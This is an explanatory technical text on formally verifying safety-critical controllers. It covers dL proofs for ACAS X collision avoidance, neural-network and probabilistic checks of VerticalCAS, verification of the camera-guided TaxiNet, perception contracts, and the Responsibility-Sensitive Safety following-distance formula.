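Take the advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", which is 25 ft/s. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot responds after a delay $d$ of at most 5 seconds. The aircraft then accelerates upwards at $a = g/4$ (about 8 ft/s²) or more until it reaches the advised rate $v_f$. Let $v$ be its present climb rate. To keep the example simple, suppose that the intruder flies level and that the pilot holds the present rate during the delay. After $t$ seconds, a pilot who does the minimum has climbed

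$$y(t) = \begin{cases} vt & \text{during the delay}\\[2pt] vt + \tfrac{a}{2}(t-d)^2 & \text{while accelerating}\\[2pt] vd + v_f(t-d) - \dfrac{(v_f - v)^2}{2a} & \text{after reaching } v_f. \end{cases}$$

A pilot who obeys may climb faster than this but not slower, so the aircraft is always on or above this path. Let $h$ be the intruder's present height above the ownship, $r$ the horizontal distance and $s$ the speed at which that distance shrinks. In a head-on encounter, the advisory is safe if, for every $t \ge 0$,

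$$|r - st| > 500\quad\lor\quad y(t) - h > 100.$$

If both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 800 ft/s, the ownship takes about 10.6 seconds after the advisory to climb 100 ft. The aircraft must still be 500 ft apart horizontally at that point, so the advisory is safe if they are at least about 8,940 ft apart when it is issued. Each extra second of delay adds 800 ft to that distance.

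Jeannin and colleagues more cautiously assume that the pilot may accelerate at up to $g/3$ in either direction during the delay. A pilot who pushes the nose down for those 5 seconds needs almost 30 seconds in all to get 100 ft above the intruder, and the distance required rises to about 24,300 ft.

The condition covers infinitely many moments. Jeannin and colleagues turned it into a few inequalities in $r$, $h$ and $v$ and proved that the two versions are equivalent, so a computer can check a state with simple arithmetic.

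### The proof in dL

Jeannin and colleagues stated their theorem about the safe regions in differential dynamic logic (dL), where $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every run of the program $\alpha$. The theorem has the form

$$\text{safe region}\ \rightarrow\ \bigl[(\text{advise};\ \text{fly})^*\bigr]\ \bigl(|r| > 500\ \lor\ |h| > 100\bigr),$$

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. In the "advise" step, the system keeps its current advisory or picks any other whose safe region contains the current state. In the "fly" step, the pilot picks any acceleration $u$ that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to

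$$\dot r = -s,\qquad \dot h = -v,\qquad \dot v = u$$

for any length of time. Since the flight may stop at any moment, "after every run" covers every moment of the encounter.

The proof uses the safe region as an invariant. An aircraft that has complied for one second is on or above what remains of the minimum path, so an advisory that was safe a second ago is still safe. Following the current advisory therefore keeps the aircraft in the safe region, as full braking did for the car approaching the wall. The system may issue a new advisory only if it passes the same test. No state in the region is an NMAC, because the condition also applies at $t = 0$.

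Jeannin and colleagues carried out the proof in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for dL whose later version is KeYmaera X. The proof keeps the acceleration and the delay as symbols, so the result holds for any values of them, and a new version of the ACAS X table doesn't require a new proof.

### Comparing the regions with the real table

The program in the theorem issues only advisories that pass the test, but the ACAS X table may issue others. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared the two at all 648,591,384,375 points of the table's grid.

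With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, about 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the test although a better one was available. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they include points where no advisory could be proved safe. With a pilot who responded at once, the share of counterexamples was slightly higher, at 2.4%, probably because a faster response makes more states solvable, and only solvable states can be counterexamples. The percentages don't describe encounters in real traffic, because grid points are 50 ft apart in altitude near the ownship and up to 4,000 ft apart further away, so dangerous states count for more.

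In one counterexample, the ownship was climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder 1,200 ft above it that was descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s. Without an advisory, they would have passed through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 ft apart. The table's advisory was "do not climb", so the ownship levelled off in the path of the descending intruder, and an NMAC followed about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then set out to improve.

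Other counterexamples are less alarming. In one, the table issued no alert while an intruder at a horizontal distance of 150 ft descended from 1,000 ft above. If the pilot climbed for a second before the system advised a descent, the aircraft came within 99.84 ft vertically, about two inches inside the 100 ft threshold for an NMAC.

Many counterexamples may not be faults, because the test requires an advisory to be safe if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice every second. But agreement at the grid points doesn't prove safety between them, because the system interpolates and, in the middle of a grid cell, can choose an advisory that isn't the best choice at any corner. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft.

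### Advisories that can still be corrected

If a system issued only advisories that are safe forever, it would have to alert early and strongly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) note in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that this could distract pilots and lead them to ignore the warnings. They therefore use a weaker requirement from earlier ACAS X work, that each advisory be "safeable", meaning that it is safe or that a later advisory can still make it safe.

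"Do not descend" can be safeable without being safe. For two level aircraft at the same altitude, it is unsafe at every distance, because a pilot can comply by staying level until the aircraft meet. Suppose they are 12,000 ft apart and closing at 800 ft/s, as before. One second later they are 11,200 ft apart, and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" is still safe from there under the simpler assumption about the delay. "Do not descend" is therefore safeable at 12,000 ft, so the system can issue it and switch to a stronger advisory later if necessary.

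Proving this in general requires knowing both how low and how high the ownship could be when the next advisory arrives. A climb advisory qualifies if either the lowest permitted path avoids the intruder until the next advisory and leaves time for a further climb advisory, or the highest permitted path stays below the intruder and leaves time for a reversal.

Safeability also guarantees that an acceptable next advisory exists. This matters because dL discards a run if no advisory passes the test in the "advise" step. Without the guarantee, a formula about every run can be true simply because no runs are left, even though real aircraft would keep flying towards each other.

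### An intruder that manoeuvres

The theorem so far assumes that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland and colleagues replace this assumption with a game between the two pilots, written in differential game logic, an extension of dL. The ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration. The intruder may then change its own vertical acceleration, within a limit $c$, any number of times before the ownship's pilot chooses again. The game uses this order because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. Proving the ownship safe requires a strategy that works against every choice the intruder could make.

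The ownship can compensate for an intruder that accelerates at up to $c$ by accelerating at $a + c$ instead of $a$. With $a = g/4$ and $c = g/8$, it must accelerate at $3g/8$. Its climb rate relative to the intruder then increases at $g/4$ or more whatever the intruder does, so the original safe region still applies, provided all vertical speeds are measured relative to the intruder.

Under this strategy, the ownship keeps accelerating at $c$ after it reaches the advised relative rate, in case the intruder does the same. Over 20 seconds at $g/8$, this adds about 80 ft/s, or 4,800 ft/min, to the ownship's climb rate. The basic game limits acceleration but not climb rate, so a real aircraft might be unable to carry out the strategy. Another version of the game lets the intruder vary the closing speed but not turn back to chase the ownship.

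These extensions make the proofs much longer. The KeYmaera X proof for a straight-flying intruder has 163 steps and takes 18 seconds to check. The proof for safeable advisories and an intruder that manoeuvres vertically has 2,782 steps and takes about 23 minutes.

### Checking neural networks against the proof

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a dL proof to check a neural network. The proof covers a program that may issue any advisory that passes the test, so it also covers any network that only chooses advisories the program could have chosen. The method also works for cars.

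The method starts with the dL program and its invariant $I$. From the program, software derives a formula $M$ that is true of a state and a new advisory exactly when the program could have issued that advisory in that state. Write $N(x)$ for the network's advisory in state $x$. It remains to check that, for every input $x$,

$$I(x)\ \rightarrow\ M\bigl(x, N(x)\bigr).$$

This is an input-output property, like the ten properties for ACAS Xu, but it comes from a proof about how the aircraft move. If it holds, the closed loop is safe for an unlimited time, with no need to simulate the flight or compute reachable sets.

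The safe regions have curved boundaries because the minimum path contains terms such as $t^2$, but most network checkers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, replaces each curve with straight pieces, chosen so that the tool never misses a violation but may report false ones. Suppose an output $y$ is unsafe when it exceeds $x^2$. The line $x - 0.25$ touches this curve at $x = 0.5$ and lies below it everywhere else, so it could serve as one of the pieces. At $x = 0.6$ the line is at 0.35 and the curve at 0.36, so an output of 0.355 causes a false alarm.

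N³V then divides the inputs into regions and passes each to an existing checker for linear conditions. When the checker reports a violation, it also returns a surrounding region in which no neuron switches between active and inactive, so the network is linear there. An exact solver can then test the original curved condition in that region and discard false alarms. For one of the networks, the formula allowed up to 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, and dividing the inputs reduced these to about 19,000 queries.

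Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight VerticalCAS networks of 270 neurons each. The previous advisory determines which network runs. They considered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship, between 6 and 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Only the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each took about 20 minutes to check. The other six failed, and the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list every region of inputs with an unsafe advisory. Proving the "do not climb" network safe required the exact solver, because the straight pieces alone produced false counterexamples.

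In one failure, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, and the network reversed it to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min. An NMAC followed 6 seconds later. Such a late reversal is dangerous because it leaves little time to gain vertical separation. Suppose the ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s and is at the intruder's altitude 6 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. If it keeps climbing, it will be 150 ft above the intruder by then. If it reverses immediately at $g/3$, it spends most of the 6 seconds changing from a climb to a descent and ends up only about 34 ft below the intruder.

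The two passes don't prove the whole system safe. Once the "do not climb" network has advised a descent at 1,500 ft/min, the next advisory comes from a network that failed. The check also ignored "clear of conflict", so a network that never alerted would have passed. When Teuber and colleagues tested some encounters with climbing or descending intruders, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that passed.

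Julian and Kochenderfer had proved similar networks safe against a level intruder, with the pilot's acceleration fixed at its average. Both results can be right because Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters forward from the start, whereas N³V considers every state in the invariant, including states that may never arise when the networks are in control. Such a state could still matter if, for example, a sensor error or an unexpected manoeuvre by the intruder leads to it.

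*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) builds the safety requirement into the network, so that unsafe advisories don't have to be found and removed afterwards. The system averages several predictors. Where an advisory isn't safeable, the system gives weight only to predictors that cannot rank it first, and limits their scores so that the average cannot rank it first either. This guarantee holds even before training. In tests on two VerticalCAS data sets, an ordinary network chose an advisory that wasn't safeable for about 0.2% of inputs, and the new design never did. The new design was about as accurate, scoring 96.7% compared with the ordinary network's 96.9% on one set and 94.8% compared with 93.9% on the other.

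### A bound on the probability of an NMAC

Li and colleagues bounded the probability that a network violates a single input-output property. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues computed an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) for smaller VerticalCAS networks.

They assume that, each second, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at $g/8$, downwards at $g/8$ or not at all. The pilot responds one second late. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the ownship accelerates upwards at $g/3$ with a probability of 50%, upwards at $g/2$ with a probability of 30% and downwards at $g/3$ with a probability of 20%.

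As in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, the program first finds the advisories possible in each cell of states. It then works backwards from the NMAC cells. For each advisory possible in an earlier cell, it finds the most dangerous cell the aircraft could reach under each possible acceleration, and averages the NMAC probabilities of those cells using the assumed probabilities of the accelerations. It keeps the highest average among the advisories. Because the program always assumes the worst within a cell, the true probability of an NMAC in this model cannot be higher than the computed one.

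If both aircraft are in level flight 40 seconds before losing horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC is below 4.73%. For any starting state at 40 seconds, it is below 6.05%. The highest value occurs when both aircraft are descending steeply. The full calculation took about ten days.

These figures depend heavily on cell size. In a trial with the intruder's descent rate fixed, the bound was 100% with the coarsest cells, which is no guarantee. For the same networks, it fell to 37.2% and then 2.7% as the program split the critical cells further. Simulations of these networks gave somewhat lower probabilities, as expected if the bound is correct but not exact.

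The bound also depends on how accurate the pilot model is. Katz and colleagues draw a new acceleration every second, so the probability of five seconds in the wrong direction is only $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125. A real pilot who has misunderstood the situation may keep going the wrong way. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, the crew of one aircraft followed an air traffic control instruction that contradicted their collision avoidance system. The calculation also tests vertical separation only when horizontal separation is lost, whereas the dL regions cover the whole time the aircraft are close.

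### Risk ratios and regulatory acceptance

Regulators did not require proof that no NMAC can happen before accepting TCAS and ACAS X. According to a 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, an internationally accepted measure of safety is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{probability of an NMAC with the system}}{\text{probability of an NMAC without it}}.$$

In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 (a ratio of about 0.016) when both did and their pilots followed the advisories.

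The simulated encounters come from statistical models of real traffic. Researchers built the models used with ACAS X from encounters in nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The models preserve relationships between variables, such as that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. Engineers draw many encounters from such a model and simulate each with and without the system. Because NMACs are rare, engineers often generate dangerous encounters at a higher rate than in real traffic and correct for this afterwards.

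Unlike the proofs, this method can include turns, sensor errors, slow pilots and two aircraft that both have the system. It also weights each failure by its likelihood. But it can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 ends in an NMAC without the system, that the system has a risk ratio of 0.125, and that an unsafe reversal causes one extra NMAC per million encounters. The fault raises the ratio only to 0.126, and a plain simulation of 100,000 encounters has about a 10% chance of including it at all. A check such as N³V finds the fault however rare it is, but cannot show how much the fault matters.

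The ratio also combines the NMACs that a system prevents with those it causes. A system that prevents 90 of 100 NMACs but causes 5 new ones has a ratio of 0.15, the same as one that prevents 85 and causes none. The "do not climb" counterexample in the ACAS X table is an NMAC that the system would have caused.

Approval requires more than a risk ratio, so developers also measure how often a system alerts unnecessarily, reverses its advice or sends aircraft through each other's altitude. While developing the airliner version of ACAS X, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems. A nine-month trial in ordinary operations led to further changes. Flight tests expose problems that a simulation leaves out, but they cannot include the most dangerous encounters because the aircraft must stay safely apart.

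Standards bodies in the United States and Europe then publish the logic and its required performance, which aviation authorities use to approve each manufacturer's equipment. After deployment, the system broadcasts every instruction to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators study records of these broadcasts for faults.

This process has been used to approve a table, whose entries engineers can list and inspect. Katz and colleagues expect systems with neural networks to need new certification processes that consider the wider system in which the network operates.

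## Keeping a camera-guided aircraft on the runway

The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds as numbers, so an engineer can write down exactly which inputs a property covers, but a camera supplies only pixels. TaxiNet is a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it points. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

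The closed-loop property is as simple as an altitude floor. Let $p$ be the distance from the centreline in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other. If the edges of the runway are at 10 m, the requirement is

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ (|p| \le 10).$$

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a small version of the network that steers a simulated Cessna at 5 m/s. Its control law, with angles in degrees, is

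$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where $\phi$ is the steering angle and $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates of position and heading. An aircraft that is 3 m off the centreline and parallel to it should steer back at 2.2°. If the network reports 3 m on the wrong side, the same formula steers the aircraft towards the edge.

It is hard to formally require that every image taken 3 m from the centreline produce an estimate close to 3 m, because shadows, tyre marks and weather all change the picture and no formula defines which images those are. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels can take about $10^{362{,}000}$ values. Hsieh therefore treats the camera and the network as one component that turns a true position into an estimated one. This makes the specification clear, but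 a proof still needs a model of that component.

### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a second network to produce the images, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a discriminator, trained at the same time, cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading and two other numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which represent whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.

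The generator produces images in the same format as the camera, so TaxiNet can take them as input. The combined network takes four numbers and returns a steering command, producing the image only as an intermediate step. Tools for networks with few inputs can therefore check it.

Katz and colleagues then worked cell by cell, much as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for collision avoidance, with 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells of positions and headings. Instead of a list of possible advisories, each cell has a smallest and a largest steering angle, which cover all allowed values of $z_1$ and $z_2$. The equations of motion are

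$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $L$ = 5 m the distance between the front and back wheels.

The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway as long as the heading error was reasonably small. In the unproved cells, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. From at least some of these cells, it leaves the runway even if both estimates are perfect. For example, if the aircraft is 9.8 m from the centreline and points 10° outwards, the control law commands about 12° of steering, but the aircraft still moves roughly another 0.4 m outwards before it turns back.

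A second result is that an aircraft starting anywhere within 10 m and 10° of the centreline reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. It can still leave the runway before reaching that region, as the aircraft in the example does.

These guarantees hold for any sequence of generated images, including one that repeats the same misleading image at every step, but they don't cover images that the generator cannot produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. They also restricted $z_1$ and $z_2$ to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near the ends of the original range, −1 to 1, often gave images with visible flaws.

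The generator's coverage was measured by computing how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. In the worst match, the two images differed only slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is reassuring for the 200 metres of runway studied, but the comparison did not include conditions such as a wet runway at dusk.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) verified the same benchmark with another method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They point out that Katz and colleagues had made the original proof feasible by shrinking colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, and by replacing their first generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it.

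Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since built a better generator, described in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions an engineer can name. Its pixel error on taxiing images kept out of training was about a fifth lower than that of the generator used in the 2021 proof, which had almost the same number of parameters.

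Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, rather than repeating the taxiing proof. They used an existing GAN to generate the car's 32 × 32 grey camera images. Their method settled all 10,000 cells of starting states, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. The method of Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% undecided. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that a generator accurately represents the camera it replaces.

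### A table of errors in place of the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed a full-size TaxiNet with 24 layers and colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Their model contains neither the images nor the network, only a record of how often each true state led to each estimate in 11,108 labelled images. They sorted positions into five bands (the centre and two on each side) and headings into three. For headings, the counts were:

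| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network was right in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%, and reported a heading to the left in 30.4%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with the controller and a coarse model of the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Suppose the aircraft is in the outermost band on the right and points straight ahead. The controller turns it right, off the taxiway, if the network places it on the centreline (24% of images from that band) and also reports a heading to the left (30.4%). The model treats the two errors as independent, so the probability is 0.24 × 0.304, or 7.3%. In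 the outermost band on the left, the corresponding probability is only 0.8%, because the network rarely mistakes a straight heading for one to the right.

A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up such products over all possible paths. An aircraft that starts on the centreline needs at least three moves to cross the taxiway's edge, 8 m away. With the published probabilities, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves is about 0.9%.

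Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that runs during operation. It rejects an image if the network's neurons respond with a pattern of activity that accompanied large errors in earlier tests. The system then takes another picture, and stops after ten rejections in a row. The check rejected 17.9% of the images. Because the network was more accurate on the rest, the chance of leaving the runway within three moves falls to about 0.4%.

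The model has only five bands and can move from the centreline to the edge in three moves, so these percentages are not predictions for a real aircraft. They also depend on the images being independent samples of what the camera will meet in operation, an assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues state. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But when low sun dazzles the camera, ten pictures taken in quick succession are nearly identical, so if one is rejected, the others probably will be too.

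Lighting changes TaxiNet's errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointed straight ahead, the network got both position and heading right in 964 bright images, and got the position right but reported an angled heading in 74. In dark images, it got both right 499 times and made that heading error 635 times. When an aircraft taxis in the dark, the dark-image error rates apply to every frame, but a single table for all conditions would mix them with the bright-image rates.

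Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address part of this problem by replacing each measured probability with an interval and computing the highest chance of failure those intervals allow. They then use data from a new environment to estimate how likely it is that the intervals still hold there. The result is a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs." They have tested the method on a synthetic task and a simple simulated car, but not yet on an aircraft.

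### An error budget for the network

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, begin with the proof instead. They calculate how wrong the estimate may be before the proof fails, and then test how often the network stays within that limit. Later work calls such a limit a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates for each true state $x$, with two conditions:

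- Conformance: in every state and every environment considered, the network's estimate lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: the closed loop is safe whenever every estimate lies in $M(x)$, whichever permitted value it takes.

Engineers can prove correctness, because it involves only the controller and the vehicle. They can only test conformance.

A small example shows both parts. An aircraft must stay within 2 m of the centreline. Once a second, the controller removes half of the estimated offset, and a crosswind $w$ then pushes the aircraft by up to 0.5 m. If $e = \hat p - p$ is the error of the estimate, the next position is

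$$p' = p - \tfrac12\,\hat p + w = \tfrac12\,p - \tfrac12\,e + w.$$

If $|p| \le 2$ and $|e| \le 1$, then $|p'| \le 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$. The condition $|p| \le 2$ is therefore an invariant as long as the error never exceeds 1 m. With an error of 1.2 m, the bound would be 2.1 m and the proof would fail.

Suppose tests find an error of at most 1 m on 99% of frames. A two-minute taxi run has 120 frames. If errors are independent, the chance that all 120 are within the limit is $0.99^{120}$, or about 30%, so the proof does not apply to about 70% of runs.

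Most of those runs would still end well, because one bad frame does little harm near the centreline. Suppose there is no wind, the aircraft starts on the centreline, the good frames are exactly right and the bad ones are all wrong by 2.4 m in the same direction. Successive bad frames take the aircraft to 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1 m, so it leaves the permitted strip on the third. How often this happens depends on how the bad frames are distributed, although they make up 1% of the total in every row:

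| Distribution of bad frames | Runs in which the aircraft leaves the strip |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | about 0.01% |
| In blocks of ten, one block per 1,000 frames | about 12% |
| All in one run out of every 100 | 1% |

Blocks of ten bad frames might come from a patch of glare or a stretch of worn paint. They are long enough to push the aircraft out and common enough to affect many runs. The last row could describe low sun throughout one run in 100. The 1% average would then mislead an airline that always operates at sunset, because all its runs would fail. A test that measures only the share of good frames cannot distinguish these cases. The test would have to record whole runs, or at least how long errors last.

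Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share of conforming estimates as a probability that the system is safe. They tested the method on a simulated road car and a farm robot rather than on TaxiNet. They divided the car's positions and headings into up to 160 cells, computed the permitted error for each cell, and compared it with the output of a lane-detection network.

In several cells, more than 90% of the estimates were within the limit, but in a band of cells through the centre of the lane, almost none were. The proof required that the car's tracking error never grow. Any movement off centre increases the error of a perfectly centred car, so the proof allowed no error in the estimate there. The low score in that band is due to this strict requirement rather than to dangerous driving. In the example above, the looser requirement of staying within 2 m would allow the estimate to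 be wrong by 3 m on the centreline.

Li and colleagues applied a contract to a simulated aircraft using a camera to land from 2.3 km out. Their algorithm discards lighting conditions in which the network's estimates are too poor, until the proof succeeds for the remaining conditions. As expected, it discarded very dim light, but it also discarded some cases of normal light in which sun glare hid the runway markings.

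Under the remaining conditions, 92.4% of sampled estimates conformed to the contract. In 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of estimates conformed and every landing met the safety requirement. But one landing left the reachable set computed for the proof, which would have been impossible if every estimate had conformed. Eight of ten landings under discarded conditions violated the requirement.

A contract can also help during operation, when the true state is unknown. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use it in reverse to predict, from each estimate, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that set. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected car had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 and made the drives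 only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the true state lay outside the predicted set.

### Robust but wrong

Many tools that verify image networks check a different property, local robustness. Take one image $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the network's estimate. The network is locally robust at $x$ if

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad |h(x') - h(x)| \le \delta.$$

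The formula requires that small changes to the pixels change the estimate by at most $\delta$, but it does not include the aircraft's true position. If a picture taken 6 m from the centreline produces an estimate of 1 m, a proof of robustness with $\delta$ = 0.1 m shows that every similar picture also produces an estimate about 5 m off. A network that returned zero for every image would be perfectly robust, but the controller would never correct the aircraft's position. Robustness supports correctness only around images for which someone has already checked the estimate.

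A passing cloud or a small turn of the aircraft can change almost every pixel by far more than $\varepsilon$, even though one or two numbers are enough to describe the change. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore models geometric changes to the image directly and computes reachable sets from them.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measure how often a network is wrong in use by its generalisation error, the total probability of all inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. Calculating this requires knowing how often each input will occur in operation. They doubt that a perfect network exists for any real application, and argue for statistical guarantees about the whole system instead of proofs about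 the network alone.

### Cameras and certification

The safety target for large transport aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). This is far stricter than any of the percentages above. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. According to the same paper, assuring a neural network often amounts in practice to measuring its accuracy on held-out data. The paper proposes examining the network's internal workings as additional evidence.

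European and US regulators have so far issued only initial guidance on certifying learned components. In Christensen and colleagues' summary, developers will have to show that the model is representative, quantify how well it generalises, and show that it behaves stably in all intended operating conditions, including rare ones.

Researchers have flown or simulated much of a camera-guided approach and landing. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data sets for camera-guided landing, lists work on formal robustness checks for networks that locate points on the runway, and on monitors that detect unreliable position estimates in flight. It concludes that landing by camera alone is technically feasible. But most of these studies rely on proprietary images or a single simulator, and few detail the conditions their data cover, so outsiders can hardly judge whether the results would hold at another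 airport.

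## The safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car's controller cannot guarantee by itself that the car will never collide, because another driver may hit it. The proofs for a taxiing aircraft could avoid this problem by assuming an empty runway. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) illustrates the problem with a car on a motorway surrounded by other cars. If they close in, the middle car cannot prevent a crash, and it can be sure of avoiding this situation only by staying off the road.

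Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model replaces the requirement "never collide" with "never cause a collision". It defines "cause" through five rules that interpret the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. A driver must also be careful where the view is blocked, and must avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

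Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety because they wanted rules they could prove things about, since test driving takes too long. They estimated that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expected society to demand that machines be 1,000 times safer, or one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and every change to the planning software would require driving those miles again.

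### The minimum distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and neither drives backwards. In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower has not yet reacted and is still accelerating. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- $\rho$, the longest time before the follower starts to brake
- $a_{\max}$, the follower's greatest acceleration during that time
- $b_{\min}$, the least braking the follower then applies
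- $b_{\max}$, the greatest braking of the leader.

Let $v_r$ be the speed of the follower (the rear car) and $v_f$ the speed of the leader (the front car). During the response time, the follower travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a_{\max}\rho$. It then needs $(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$ to stop. The leader stops after $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$. The gap must cover the difference:

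$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a_{\max}$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The follower travels 15.25 m before it brakes and 120.1 m while braking. The leader travels 56.25 m while braking. The minimum distance is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 m.

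The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, but the cars could collide while both are still moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the leader then slows down faster than the follower, so the gap shrinks until both stop. The smallest gap is therefore either at the start or at the end.

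Without this assumption, the formula can give too short a distance. Suppose the follower travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives 25.3 m, but the follower needs 26.9 m. The cars are closest 3.75 seconds after the leader begins to brake, when both are still moving at 5 m/s.

The minimum distance depends largely on the values chosen for the four assumptions. This table shows the distance at 30 m/s for several sets of values, all with an acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response time.

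| Response time | Follower's least braking | Leader's greatest braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 70 m |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 127 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 135 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 19 m |

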